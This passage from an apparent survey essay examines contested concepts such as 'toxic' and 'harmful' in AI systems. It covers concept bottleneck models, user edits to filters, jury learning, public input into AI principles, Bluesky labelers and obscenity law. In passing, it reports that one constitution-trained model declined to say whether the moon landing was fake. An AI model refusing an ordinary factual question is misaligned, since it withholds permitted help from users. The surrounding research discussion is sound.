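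The study may understate the difficulty with definitions. Jhaver and colleagues took their comments from the survey dataset of Kumar and colleagues, in which five people had rated each comment on a five-point scale, and dropped every comment whose ratings differed by more than one point. Participants therefore tried out a contested concept on comments that raters had largely agreed about.

In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 23 disabled social media users about filters for ableist comments, first in interviews and then in eight small focus groups. The filter designs included a single switch for ableism, a setting for its intensity, and separate switches for different types. Most participants preferred the separate switches because they could more easily tell what the filter would remove.

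Filtering by type also lets a user avoid part of the argument about definitions. Earlier research classifies "you're so inspirational" as a patronising remark, but readers could disagree about whether it is ableist. A user who can block slurs and still see patronising remarks doesn't have to settle that question. Participants also liked content warnings, which keep the label but let the reader decide whether to look. They doubted that AI could recognise ableism and feared it would hide disabled people's posts that used reclaimed words.

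Both studies dealt with contested concepts, but they gathered opinions about controls and did not measure whether users' edits improved decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) measured this in two experiments with 705 people, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, helped by a model that used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart using six visible features, such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

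| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| With the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| With the answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| With the answer and concepts they could edit | 83% | 83% |
| Concepts edited when the model's value matched the dataset | 9% | 5% |
| Concepts edited when it did not match | 22% | 33% |
| Accuracy on items where they edited something | 82% | 88% |
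| Accuracy on items where they edited nothing | 83% | 79% |

With sparrows, participants were more than six times as likely to edit a value that the dataset contradicted as one it supported. With emails, the ratio was less than two and a half. The lower ratio is consistent with some people applying their own idea of "time pressure", but careless edits would produce the same pattern. The wording may also have contributed. The dataset had labels such as "urgency", and Bogani and colleagues renamed some labels for clarity, so some participants were editing a word that the original labels had not used.

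The tasks differed in more than the vagueness of their concepts, so the results don't establish that vague concepts make edits useless. People are surer of themselves with emails than with sparrows, and the researchers checked the sparrow labels by hand and used only photographs in which all six features were visible. Participants also chose which items to edit, so the items with edits may have differed from the rest. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so in either experiment. "Time pressure" is open to interpretation but hardly value-laden, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a concept such as "manipulative".

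### Unsure users and unwanted concepts

A user may want to give a probability that a concept is present instead of a plain yes or no. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. They showed 89 people two bird photographs each and asked how likely every plausible colour, shape or pattern was, which produced nearly 5,000 sets of probabilities. When the researchers fed these sets to concept models, some corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a correct prediction wrong.

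Models trained only on definite labels performed poorly when given uncertain edits. Training on uncertain labels helped, but in simulations with handwritten digits, too much uncertainty in training hurt performance. The way people were asked for labels also mattered. In the original bird dataset, workers could mark an answer as "probably" right, and the number researchers chose to represent "probably" sometimes changed the models' accuracy greatly.

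People are typically unsure about a bird because a wing hides the tail or because a colour lies between orange and red. A value of 0.5 for "toxic" could mean that the user can't tell whether a comment is sarcastic, that the comment is on the border of the operator's definition, or that it fits the user's own definition but not the operator's. Better handling of probabilities would help with the first case and perhaps the second, but not the third, because a disagreement over definitions isn't a matter of degree. Collins and colleagues did not test any contested concept.

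Someone who rejects a definition altogether may prefer to remove the concept. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model she can only set it to 0, and "attractive: 0" tells the model that the person in the picture is unattractive. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, built a model that can tell the difference. It receives the concept values c together with a list m of ones and zeros that marks which concepts are in use:

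input = [c × m, m]

The product sets an unused concept to 0, and the second part marks this 0 as "not in use". During training, the researchers switched concepts off at random, so the model learned to predict from the rest. They mention "subjective attractiveness" as a concept a user might want to exclude.

Barker and colleagues acknowledge that removing the concept does not remove all of its influence, because other concepts may be correlated with it. Park and He could usually predict CelebA's "attractive" label from the other labels, so a user who switches off "attractive" but leaves "young" and "heavy makeup" on may remove little of its influence.

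Barker and colleagues tested the model on celebrity faces, but they studied people's choices only with birds. Thirty people each looked at 30 photographs and picked which of 28 concepts they thought were relevant to the species. When several people saw the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average. The model did worse with the sets people chose than with random sets of the same size, partly because people favoured general features such as shape over more informative ones such as the colour of the nape. It reached its best accuracy, 76.1%, with sets of six concepts picked by an algorithm.

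That warning is fair when users pick concepts for identifying birds. It applies less to contested concepts, because a person who removes "attractive" from a hiring tool may already know that the concept predicts past hiring decisions.

### Remedies and their costs

A user can't make a correction without knowing the concept's definition, so an interface should at least show it, along with some examples. Jhaver and colleagues' participants asked for both. Examples close to either side of the border are more useful than typical ones, because people with different definitions mostly agree about typical cases. For instance, an interface could show one sneer that the operator counts as toxic and one that it doesn't.

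One participant objected that examples show people the things they want to avoid. Publishing a definition also invites criticism, but Jhaver and colleagues think platforms should accept this in order to give people a tool they can understand. For images, *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) proposes showing the parts that the model treats as evidence for a concept. Users can remove or replace a misleading part, which may correct several predictions at once. This should work better for "striped chest" than for "attractive", which doesn't correspond to a particular part of a face.

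If the user knows the definition, she can see that she is about to make a substitution, but she still has no better way to get what she wants. If she can relabel examples, the system can learn her definition and change the order of the posts as well as the cut-off. In the filter example, if she reviews 50 hidden posts, she will find about 25 to restore. But the 50 posts that the filter missed are scattered among the 800 visible ones, one in every 16, so she has to mark them as she reads. One participant in Jhaver and colleagues' study suggested doing this while scrolling.

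Relabelling takes effort that several participants were unwilling to make. One said of social media that "this is supposed to be fun!" Relabelling also isn't enough when the concept feeds a larger prediction. On the imaginary forum, even if the detector learned to count condescension as toxic, the prediction would still use a weight of 0.50 that was fitted to insults. The developer would have to refit the weight using complaints about the comments the user calls toxic, and a single user may not label enough of them.

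*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weights with a language model, which predicts the answer from the names of the detected concepts and a few worked examples. A user can then edit in words, for example by saying that the bird's eye is white, adding a feature that was never on the list, or telling the model to ignore size. Even without edits, the system was more accurate on the bird dataset than an ordinary concept bottleneck model (81.5% against 75.2%).

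On a forum, a user of such a system could make her substitution explicit by writing "by toxic I mean insults and condescension, not swearing". The language model would still have to decide what counts as condescension, and models differ considerably in how they apply such words. The worked examples would still pair the old use of "toxic" with the old decisions unless someone rewrote them. Free text also makes forcing easier, because the user can argue for the answer she wants.

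The experiments, which covered birds, other animals, blood cells, textures, food, flowers and everyday objects, provide little evidence about such uses. For the datasets without concept labels, a second language model that knew the correct answer chose the edits. Its edits raised accuracy above that of fully trained baselines within five steps, but this is again a test of forcing. The researchers acknowledge that a language model adds running costs and may bring harmful knowledge into sensitive uses.

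An interface could also show how the ratings split. A user who disagrees with all ten raters has reason to look again, while one who sees a six-to-four split learns that the case is disputed. But the split doesn't show why the raters disagree, and it may nudge her towards the majority even if they define the concept differently. A new post has no ratings, so a model would have to estimate the split, and the developer could train that model only if they had kept the individual ratings. Feeding a value of 0.6 straight into a model trained on yes-or-no labels would also be a mistake, because such models handled uncertain values badly in Collins and colleagues' tests.

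The most direct way to separate the three acts is to ask the user. When she switches a post to "toxic", the interface can show the operator's definition and ask whether the post fits it. If she says yes, she is making a correction, and the developer can use it to retrain the detector. If she says no, the interface can ask whether she would still call the post toxic. If she would, she is making a substitution, which belongs in her personal settings or in a report to whoever maintains the definition. If she wouldn't, she only wants the post gone, so the system should hide it for her and leave the concept's value unchanged. A plain "hide" button would make many edits of this last kind unnecessary.

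None of the user studies above tested this or a display of split ratings. Two questions per edit is a lot to ask when a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants made no edits. People may also misjudge their own reasons, especially if the definition is vague enough to fit almost anything. Users will answer honestly only while nothing depends on their answers. Once they learn that the system retrains on corrections and ignores everything else, those who want a stricter filter will say that every post fits the definition.

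## Who should decide the definition

When a user reports that a forum's definition of "toxic" is wrong, somebody has to decide whether to change it. That could be the system's developer or operator, experts, a representative sample of the public, the people the system affects most, or each user separately. Nobody would need to decide if the designers dropped the concept or showed several definitions side by side. Plunkett and Sundell's idea of metalinguistic negotiation helps explain why people keep arguing over a definition they all understand, but it doesn't settle whose definition a system should adopt.

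### The operator

The operator's claim rests on accountability:

1. An overseer can hold a system to a standard only if someone has stated the standard and everyone who checks the system uses the same one.
2. Someone therefore has to write the standard and keep it up to date.
3. The operator can change the system and has to answer for what it does.
4. So the operator should write the standard.

A stated definition helps auditors and the organizations they audit settle disagreements about a label. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 posts that a forum hid as toxic and judges 300 of them harmless. If the forum defines a toxic post as one that insults a person, she can count how many of the 300 contain an insult, and the forum's managers can check her count. Without a definition, the managers can answer that her idea of toxicity differs from theirs, and neither side can show that the other is wrong.

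Bluesky, a social network, publishes a short definition of each of its moderation labels, which makes audits easier. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, read 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had labelled. If the researchers applied the definitions as Bluesky means them, this gap points to a serious failure. Otherwise, part of it may come from their broader idea of harm. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly describes its published specification as a reference point that outsiders can criticise.

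The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker, because being answerable for a system doesn't entitle a company to write the standard for it. A railway answers for the speed of its trains, but a regulator can set the limit. An operator that sets its own standard can choose an easy one or leave it vague. Iyer (2024), in *Examining the Use of the Words “Health” and “Toxicity” in Content Moderation*, summarises interviews by Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie with volunteers who moderate Facebook groups. Facebook gave these volunteers no guidance on what to remove, and they had no consistent definition of "toxic". One associated the word mainly with masculinity, and another knew it only as a description of romantic relationships. The three researchers argue that such words let platforms appear to be diagnosing a problem while avoiding blame for causing it.

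Critics will attack an easy standard once it is public, whoever wrote it, so the prospect of public criticism is not a reason to prefer the operator's own standard. Accountability requires a single stated standard, but someone other than the operator can write it. France's decree on video surveillance, for example, gave overseers a list of eight events, and the operators did not write that list.

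### Experts

The argument for experts is short:

1. People with training or long experience apply some concepts more accurately than others do.
2. More accurate concepts lead to better decisions.
3. So experts should define the concepts in their field.

Few people would object to this for "bone spur", but for "toxic" the first premise is doubtful, because nobody can measure accuracy without first choosing a definition. An experienced moderator may know which posts will start a fight, but that knowledge doesn't settle how many harmless posts she should delete to prevent one fight. Experts also disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they judged.

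One reply draws on Williams's view that a person has to grasp the point of a thick concept to apply it. If he is right, years of practice may teach people something that no written guide contains. This is a good reason to consult moderators, but their judgement can be hard to check. One moderator in the Facebook interviews could not explain why certain posts "will go bad" and refused them anyway. Such judgements may often be right, but an overseer has no way to examine them. Experts have a much stronger claim to settle the factual parts of a definition, such as which dose of a painkiller is dangerous.

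### A representative public

The case for asking the public depends on fairness:

1. A definition that binds a whole society should be one that its members can accept as fair.
2. They disagree about the definition, so the most they can all accept is the procedure for choosing it.
3. A procedure is fair if it gives everyone an equal say.
4. A vote among a representative sample gives everyone an equal say.
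5. So a representative sample should choose the definition.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to find the true moral theory.

The third premise is open to doubt when some people have much more at stake than others. Suppose a site asks 1,000 people whether a slur counts as harmful, and ten of them belong to the group the slur targets. All ten could vote yes and barely affect the result.

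One approach is to ask people to choose rules without knowing how the rules will affect them, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In an experiment that used this method to choose rules for AI, it increased participants' concern for fairness and their support for protecting the worst-off. But even a fair-minded voter won't know how a slur affects people if she has never heard it.

### The people who bear the harm

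That lack of knowledge is the basis of the argument from standing:

1. People who often suffer a harm recognise forms of it that others miss.
2. A definition written without their knowledge will leave those forms out.
3. The same people will then suffer from the omission.
4. So they should have the main say over the definition.

The first premise has some support. In Lee and colleagues' study, two of the foreign panels did not label a slur for Aboriginal Australians hateful. *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) gives another example on behalf of Blacksky, which runs online communities for Black users and has its own moderation labels. The example is "digital blackface", a term that covers, among other things, non-Black people's use of pictures and clips of Black people to express their own emotions. Someone who had never heard this complaint would be unlikely to include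 the practice in a definition of harassment.

The argument is weaker when a group is treated as having one opinion. Gordon and colleagues tested how well a model could predict individual people's toxicity ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model that knew nothing about the raters was wrong by 0.90 points on average. Adding group memberships such as race, gender and politics reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding information about the individual rater reduced it to 0.61. Group membership provided less than a third of the total improvement.

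Even people who share an identity may reject those who claim to act for them. Aegis was a moderation service mainly for LGBTQIA+ and marginalised users of Bluesky. According to *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024), it closed in June 2024 after its own community criticised its moderators' alleged behaviour and labelling mistakes.

Affected groups can also have opposing interests. At a railway station, people who have had a suitcase stolen and men whom guards have repeatedly stopped for no good reason both know something about suspicious behaviour, but they may well want to define it differently.

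Defenders of standing can reply that a divided group may still know more than anyone else. If 60% of the people a slur targets find a particular use of it insulting, their answers are better evidence than a unanimous guess by outsiders. This is a reason to ask many members of the group and record their disagreements. But it doesn't give the group sole authority over what happens to a post, because the person who wrote the post also has something to lose.

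### The individual user

A person's control over her own feed has a simpler justification:

1. Adults may decide for themselves what to read.
2. A filter on a person's own feed affects only what she reads.
3. So she should define the concepts that her filter uses.

When a user hides a post, its writer loses a reader but had no right to her attention. This argument fails for many other edits, which can deprive people of something they do have a right to. A guard who changes "suspicious" from "no" to "yes" may expose a passenger to a search. He is free to form his own opinion of the passenger, but that doesn't entitle him to have the passenger searched. An ordinary user can also affect other people if the operator retrains a shared filter on her edits.

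Personal definitions may cause problems even when nobody else sees the filtered feed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that if a model interprets "equality" differently for different users, those users may assume they share a meaning and misunderstand one another. A designer can reduce this risk by labelling the results of personal rules differently, for example as "hidden by your settings", and keeping the word "toxic" for the common standard.

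### Nobody

The remaining option is to avoid choosing a single definition:

1. For some concepts, no person or group has the authority to impose a definition on everyone else.
2. A system that shows a single verdict imposes a definition.
3. So the system should drop the concept or show verdicts under several definitions.

Dropping a concept works well when the decision doesn't need it. For example, an employer has no good reason to include "attractive" in a hiring tool. In other cases, a designer can replace the word with observable facts, as the French decree did. But dropping a concept isn't always neutral. A forum that stops judging toxicity will leave insults up, which favours the people who post them over the people they insult.

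Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that an interface could show several interpretations side by side with brief reasons, and let the user switch between a best guess and the alternatives. The reply about painkiller doses, for example, could appear as harmful under one definition and harmless under another. This is useful to a person who will make the decision herself, but less useful for an automatic filter, which must either show or hide the reply. Someone also still has to choose which definitions the interface displays.

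### Whether authority should follow the consequences

The difference between the reader and the guard suggests a general rule that the people who bear the consequences of a definition should have authority over it. The rule is more plausible if it covers only the value judgements in a definition and leaves the facts to whoever knows them best. For example, patients suffer if a bone spur is wrongly diagnosed, but hardly anyone thinks they should define "bone spur". They do have authority over how much pain would justify an operation.

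| Concept and use | Who bears the consequences | Who should settle the value judgements |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" in a personal filter | The reader | The reader |
| "Toxic" as a reason to delete posts | Writers, targets and other readers | A body that hears from all of them and publishes its rule |
| "Suspicious" as a reason for a search | The person searched, and anyone whom a missed crime would hurt | A legislature or court that sets limits for the guard |
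| "Harmful" in a chatbot's default settings | Users and third parties | A public process for risks to third parties, and users for the rest |

One difficulty is that the definition of "harmful" partly determines who gets a say in defining it, because people have to know what counts as a harm before they can identify who bears it. Everyone who might read a crude joke has a stake in the definition if offence counts, but almost nobody does if only injury counts.

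The rule is better for excluding candidates than for choosing among the rest. It gives a clear reason why a guard should not set his own standard of suspicion. But when a definition affects writers, targets and readers differently, they still need a procedure for deciding.

### Models that settle a meaning without a procedure

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argued in March 2026 that language models increasingly settle such questions with no procedure at all. They call this *ambiguity collapse*, which happens when a model encounters a term with several legitimate interpretations and resolves it to just one, bypassing the ways in which people normally argue about meaning. Their objection to the loss of human authority has roughly these steps:

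1. Reasonable people can defend several interpretations of a term such as "harmful".
2. Choosing one of them exercises power over people who prefer another.
3. Such a choice is legitimate when identifiable people make it, give their reasons and allow others to contest it.
4. A model that returns a single verdict makes the choice without these safeguards.
5. So its verdict lacks the legitimacy that a proper procedure would give it.

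One example is an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered that it could. Judges would ordinarily compare several definitions and publish reasons that lawyers could challenge on appeal. ChatGPT's explanation was tidy but left out the rival interpretations that made the case difficult.

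People also often settle ambiguous terms, and often badly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ because so many people consult the same few systems, because users may treat a polished answer as final, and because human institutions usually have traceable procedures. The last difference matters most for legitimacy. As examples of such procedures, they note that American courts follow earlier rulings and can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour, and that legislatures leave records that help judges interpret what they wrote. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, has no comparable safeguards.

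He et al. want to reduce disagreement between judge models, but Gur-Arieh et al. would still be concerned if every model agreed. If all of them used the same interpretation of "humanity's benefit", users might never discover that there were others.

A system often has to settle on one interpretation to work. A filter has to hide a post or show it, and a school that asks which library books contain "sex acts" needs a list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this, and object only when the choice causes one of the harms they describe. But the need for a choice does not answer the fourth step of the argument, because the model doesn't have to make the choice alone. The operator could settle the interpretation beforehand through an open procedure and write it into the model's instructions.

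No instructions will cover every case, so the model will still have to interpret some cases itself. For these, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a pipeline in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who write the policy. This can reveal unclear wording, but it will miss a contested interpretation that the model applies consistently to every paraphrase.

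### Choosing a jury of raters

Gordon and colleagues' *jury learning* lets an operator choose whose judgement a classifier follows. They trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' survey, which covers 107,620 comments, to predict how each participant would rate a new comment. The operator specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system randomly draws matching participants, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median. A comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1 on the scale from 0 to 4.

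A simple example shows how much depends on the composition. Suppose a comment about women would get a rating of 1.6 from every woman and 0.6 from every man. A jury with six women gives an average of

(6 × 1.6 + 6 × 0.6) / 12 = 1.1

which makes the comment toxic. With three women the average falls to 0.85, and the comment stays up.

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and analysed the juries of 16. White people had supplied 74% of the ratings in the original data. Compared with that data, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of people who weren't White and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, who were very rare in the data. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. These changes tended to be on divisive comments, as two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments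 whose label changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

The method is an improvement because it makes a hidden choice visible, but the operator still makes the choice. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. In an American court, the parties to a case can argue about who sits on the jury. The researchers suggest that operators publish the composition of their juries so that people can object in a similar way. They also warn that a company might use its jury to avoid blame for its decisions.

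The comparison with a court has limits. The "jurors" never read or discuss the new comment, because the system only predicts what each would think. Operators can also choose jurors only by characteristics the original researchers asked about, so they could not select people who have experienced stalking unless a survey had recorded that experience.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to help write principles for a language model. Huang and colleagues report that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools could not match it by race. The researchers also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

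Their rule for choosing statements gave some protection to minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and each statement got a score:

score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

Suppose group 1 contains two thirds of the participants. If 95% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 agree with a statement, overall support is 80%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, below the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

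*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the exercise still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule addresses this objection for the two groups the software found, but not for smaller ones. For instance, if disabled participants made up 5% of each group, a statement could pass easily even if they all opposed it.

The researchers also made many of the choices themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, removed statements they considered hateful or irrelevant, and merged similar ones. They set the cut-off so the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list at the time. The two lists shared about half of their concepts.

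A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list in all nine categories of one test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the first explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

But the participants mostly chose words without defining them. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful reply, so the model had to decide what respect required. He and colleagues criticise such principles as vague. They also point out that participants proposed conflicting principles. One was that AI should be accepting of all races and religions, and another was that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the chosen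 principles.

OpenAI avoided part of this problem by asking people about concrete cases. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their rankings. A language model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's published Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

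Rankings of actual replies show more about what people mean by "respectful" than a vote on the word does. But OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the replies, so participants could not raise problems the company had not thought to include. The 80% figure also measures participants' agreement with one model's interpretation of the specification. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might have interpreted it differently, and that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. If that training moved the model's rankings closer to the participants', the figure overstates their agreement with the written text.

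Researchers and a language model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company was less willing to change its highest-ranking rules, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants. There were defensible reasons for the internal review, such as the risk that a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation, but it meant that the public only supplied evidence for OpenAI's decision.

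### Moderation services that users choose

On Bluesky, separate services called labelers attach labels such as "rude" or "satire" to posts. Anyone can run a labeler and define its labels. Users decide whether to hide posts with a given label, see a warning first or ignore the label, so they can accept a labeler's definition of "threat" without hiding the posts that carry the label.

Bluesky's own labeler remains the default for everyone because the company builds it into the app and other services only add to it. Users who reject it must switch to another app on the same network. For 2025, Bluesky (2026) reports 16.49 million labels, 95.34% of them automatic and most of them for sexual content. Human moderators applied the label "rude", which the company defines as disrespect without a constructive purpose, about 295,000 times. Singh and colleagues found that half of the "rude" labels appeared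 more than eight days after the post, whereas the typical label for pornography took seven seconds.

Bluesky also received more than 14,000 submissions from the public while revising its rules, and 267,509 users appealed against its decisions in 2025. *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026) describes a new place in the app where users can see actions against them and challenge most of those actions. Previously, users usually got no message when their content was labelled as adult. An appeal helps a user whose post doesn't fit the definition of "rude", but it does less for someone who thinks the definition is wrong, unless the company also uses appeals to revise its rules.

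Independent labelers could meet that need, but users have to find them and subscribe, which Singh and colleagues expect to limit their reach. Labelers also need people and money to keep going. The two largest independent moderation services, one of which was Aegis, both closed in June 2024. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* acknowledges that no single company can get safety right for every culture. It describes a grant fund of $10,000 in total, which was no longer accepting applications as of 2025.

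A user who subscribes to a labeler chooses who will define "rude" for her, and the labeler then makes the detailed decisions. This respects her autonomy because she can leave. But Bluesky also runs labelers to comply with national law in Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, and users who connect from those countries can't leave these labelers or change the settings. These labelers applied only 115 labels in 2025, but for those posts and accounts a legal authority took priority over the user's preference.

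### Community standards in obscenity law

American courts have long experience of sharing out authority over a contested word. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a work is legally obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex.
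- It shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the law specifically defines.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The test divides the decision between legislators and jurors. Legislators must state in advance what conduct the law covers, which meets the demand for accountability. Jurors then judge what their community would accept, even if they personally find the work harmless or disgusting. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the court held that jurors should decide whether a work has serious value by asking whether a reasonable person would find such value in it, rather than by relying on local opinion.

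Judges can also overrule a jury. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court reversed a cinema manager's conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*, because the film did not show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. None of the four AI procedures lets an independent body overrule the operator's definition.

Someone still has to decide which community counts. *Jenkins* allowed a trial judge to tell jurors to apply "community standards" without specifying a community. Prosecutors can also determine the community by choosing where to bring a case. In the 1990s, Robert and Carleen Thomas ran an online bulletin board from California that offered sexually explicit images to paying members. A postal inspector joined from Memphis, Tennessee, and downloaded some of the images. Federal prosecutors brought the case in Memphis, where a jury convicted the couple under local standards.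 An appeals court upheld the convictions in 1996.

If a chatbot applies the strictest community's definition of "harmful" worldwide, that community limits what everyone else can read. Several Supreme Court justices raised this concern about an internet law based on community standards in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), although the court held that the use of such standards did not by itself make the law unconstitutional. A developer could instead apply a separate standard in each country, but would then have to decide whether the government, a national majority or a minority within the country should set it.
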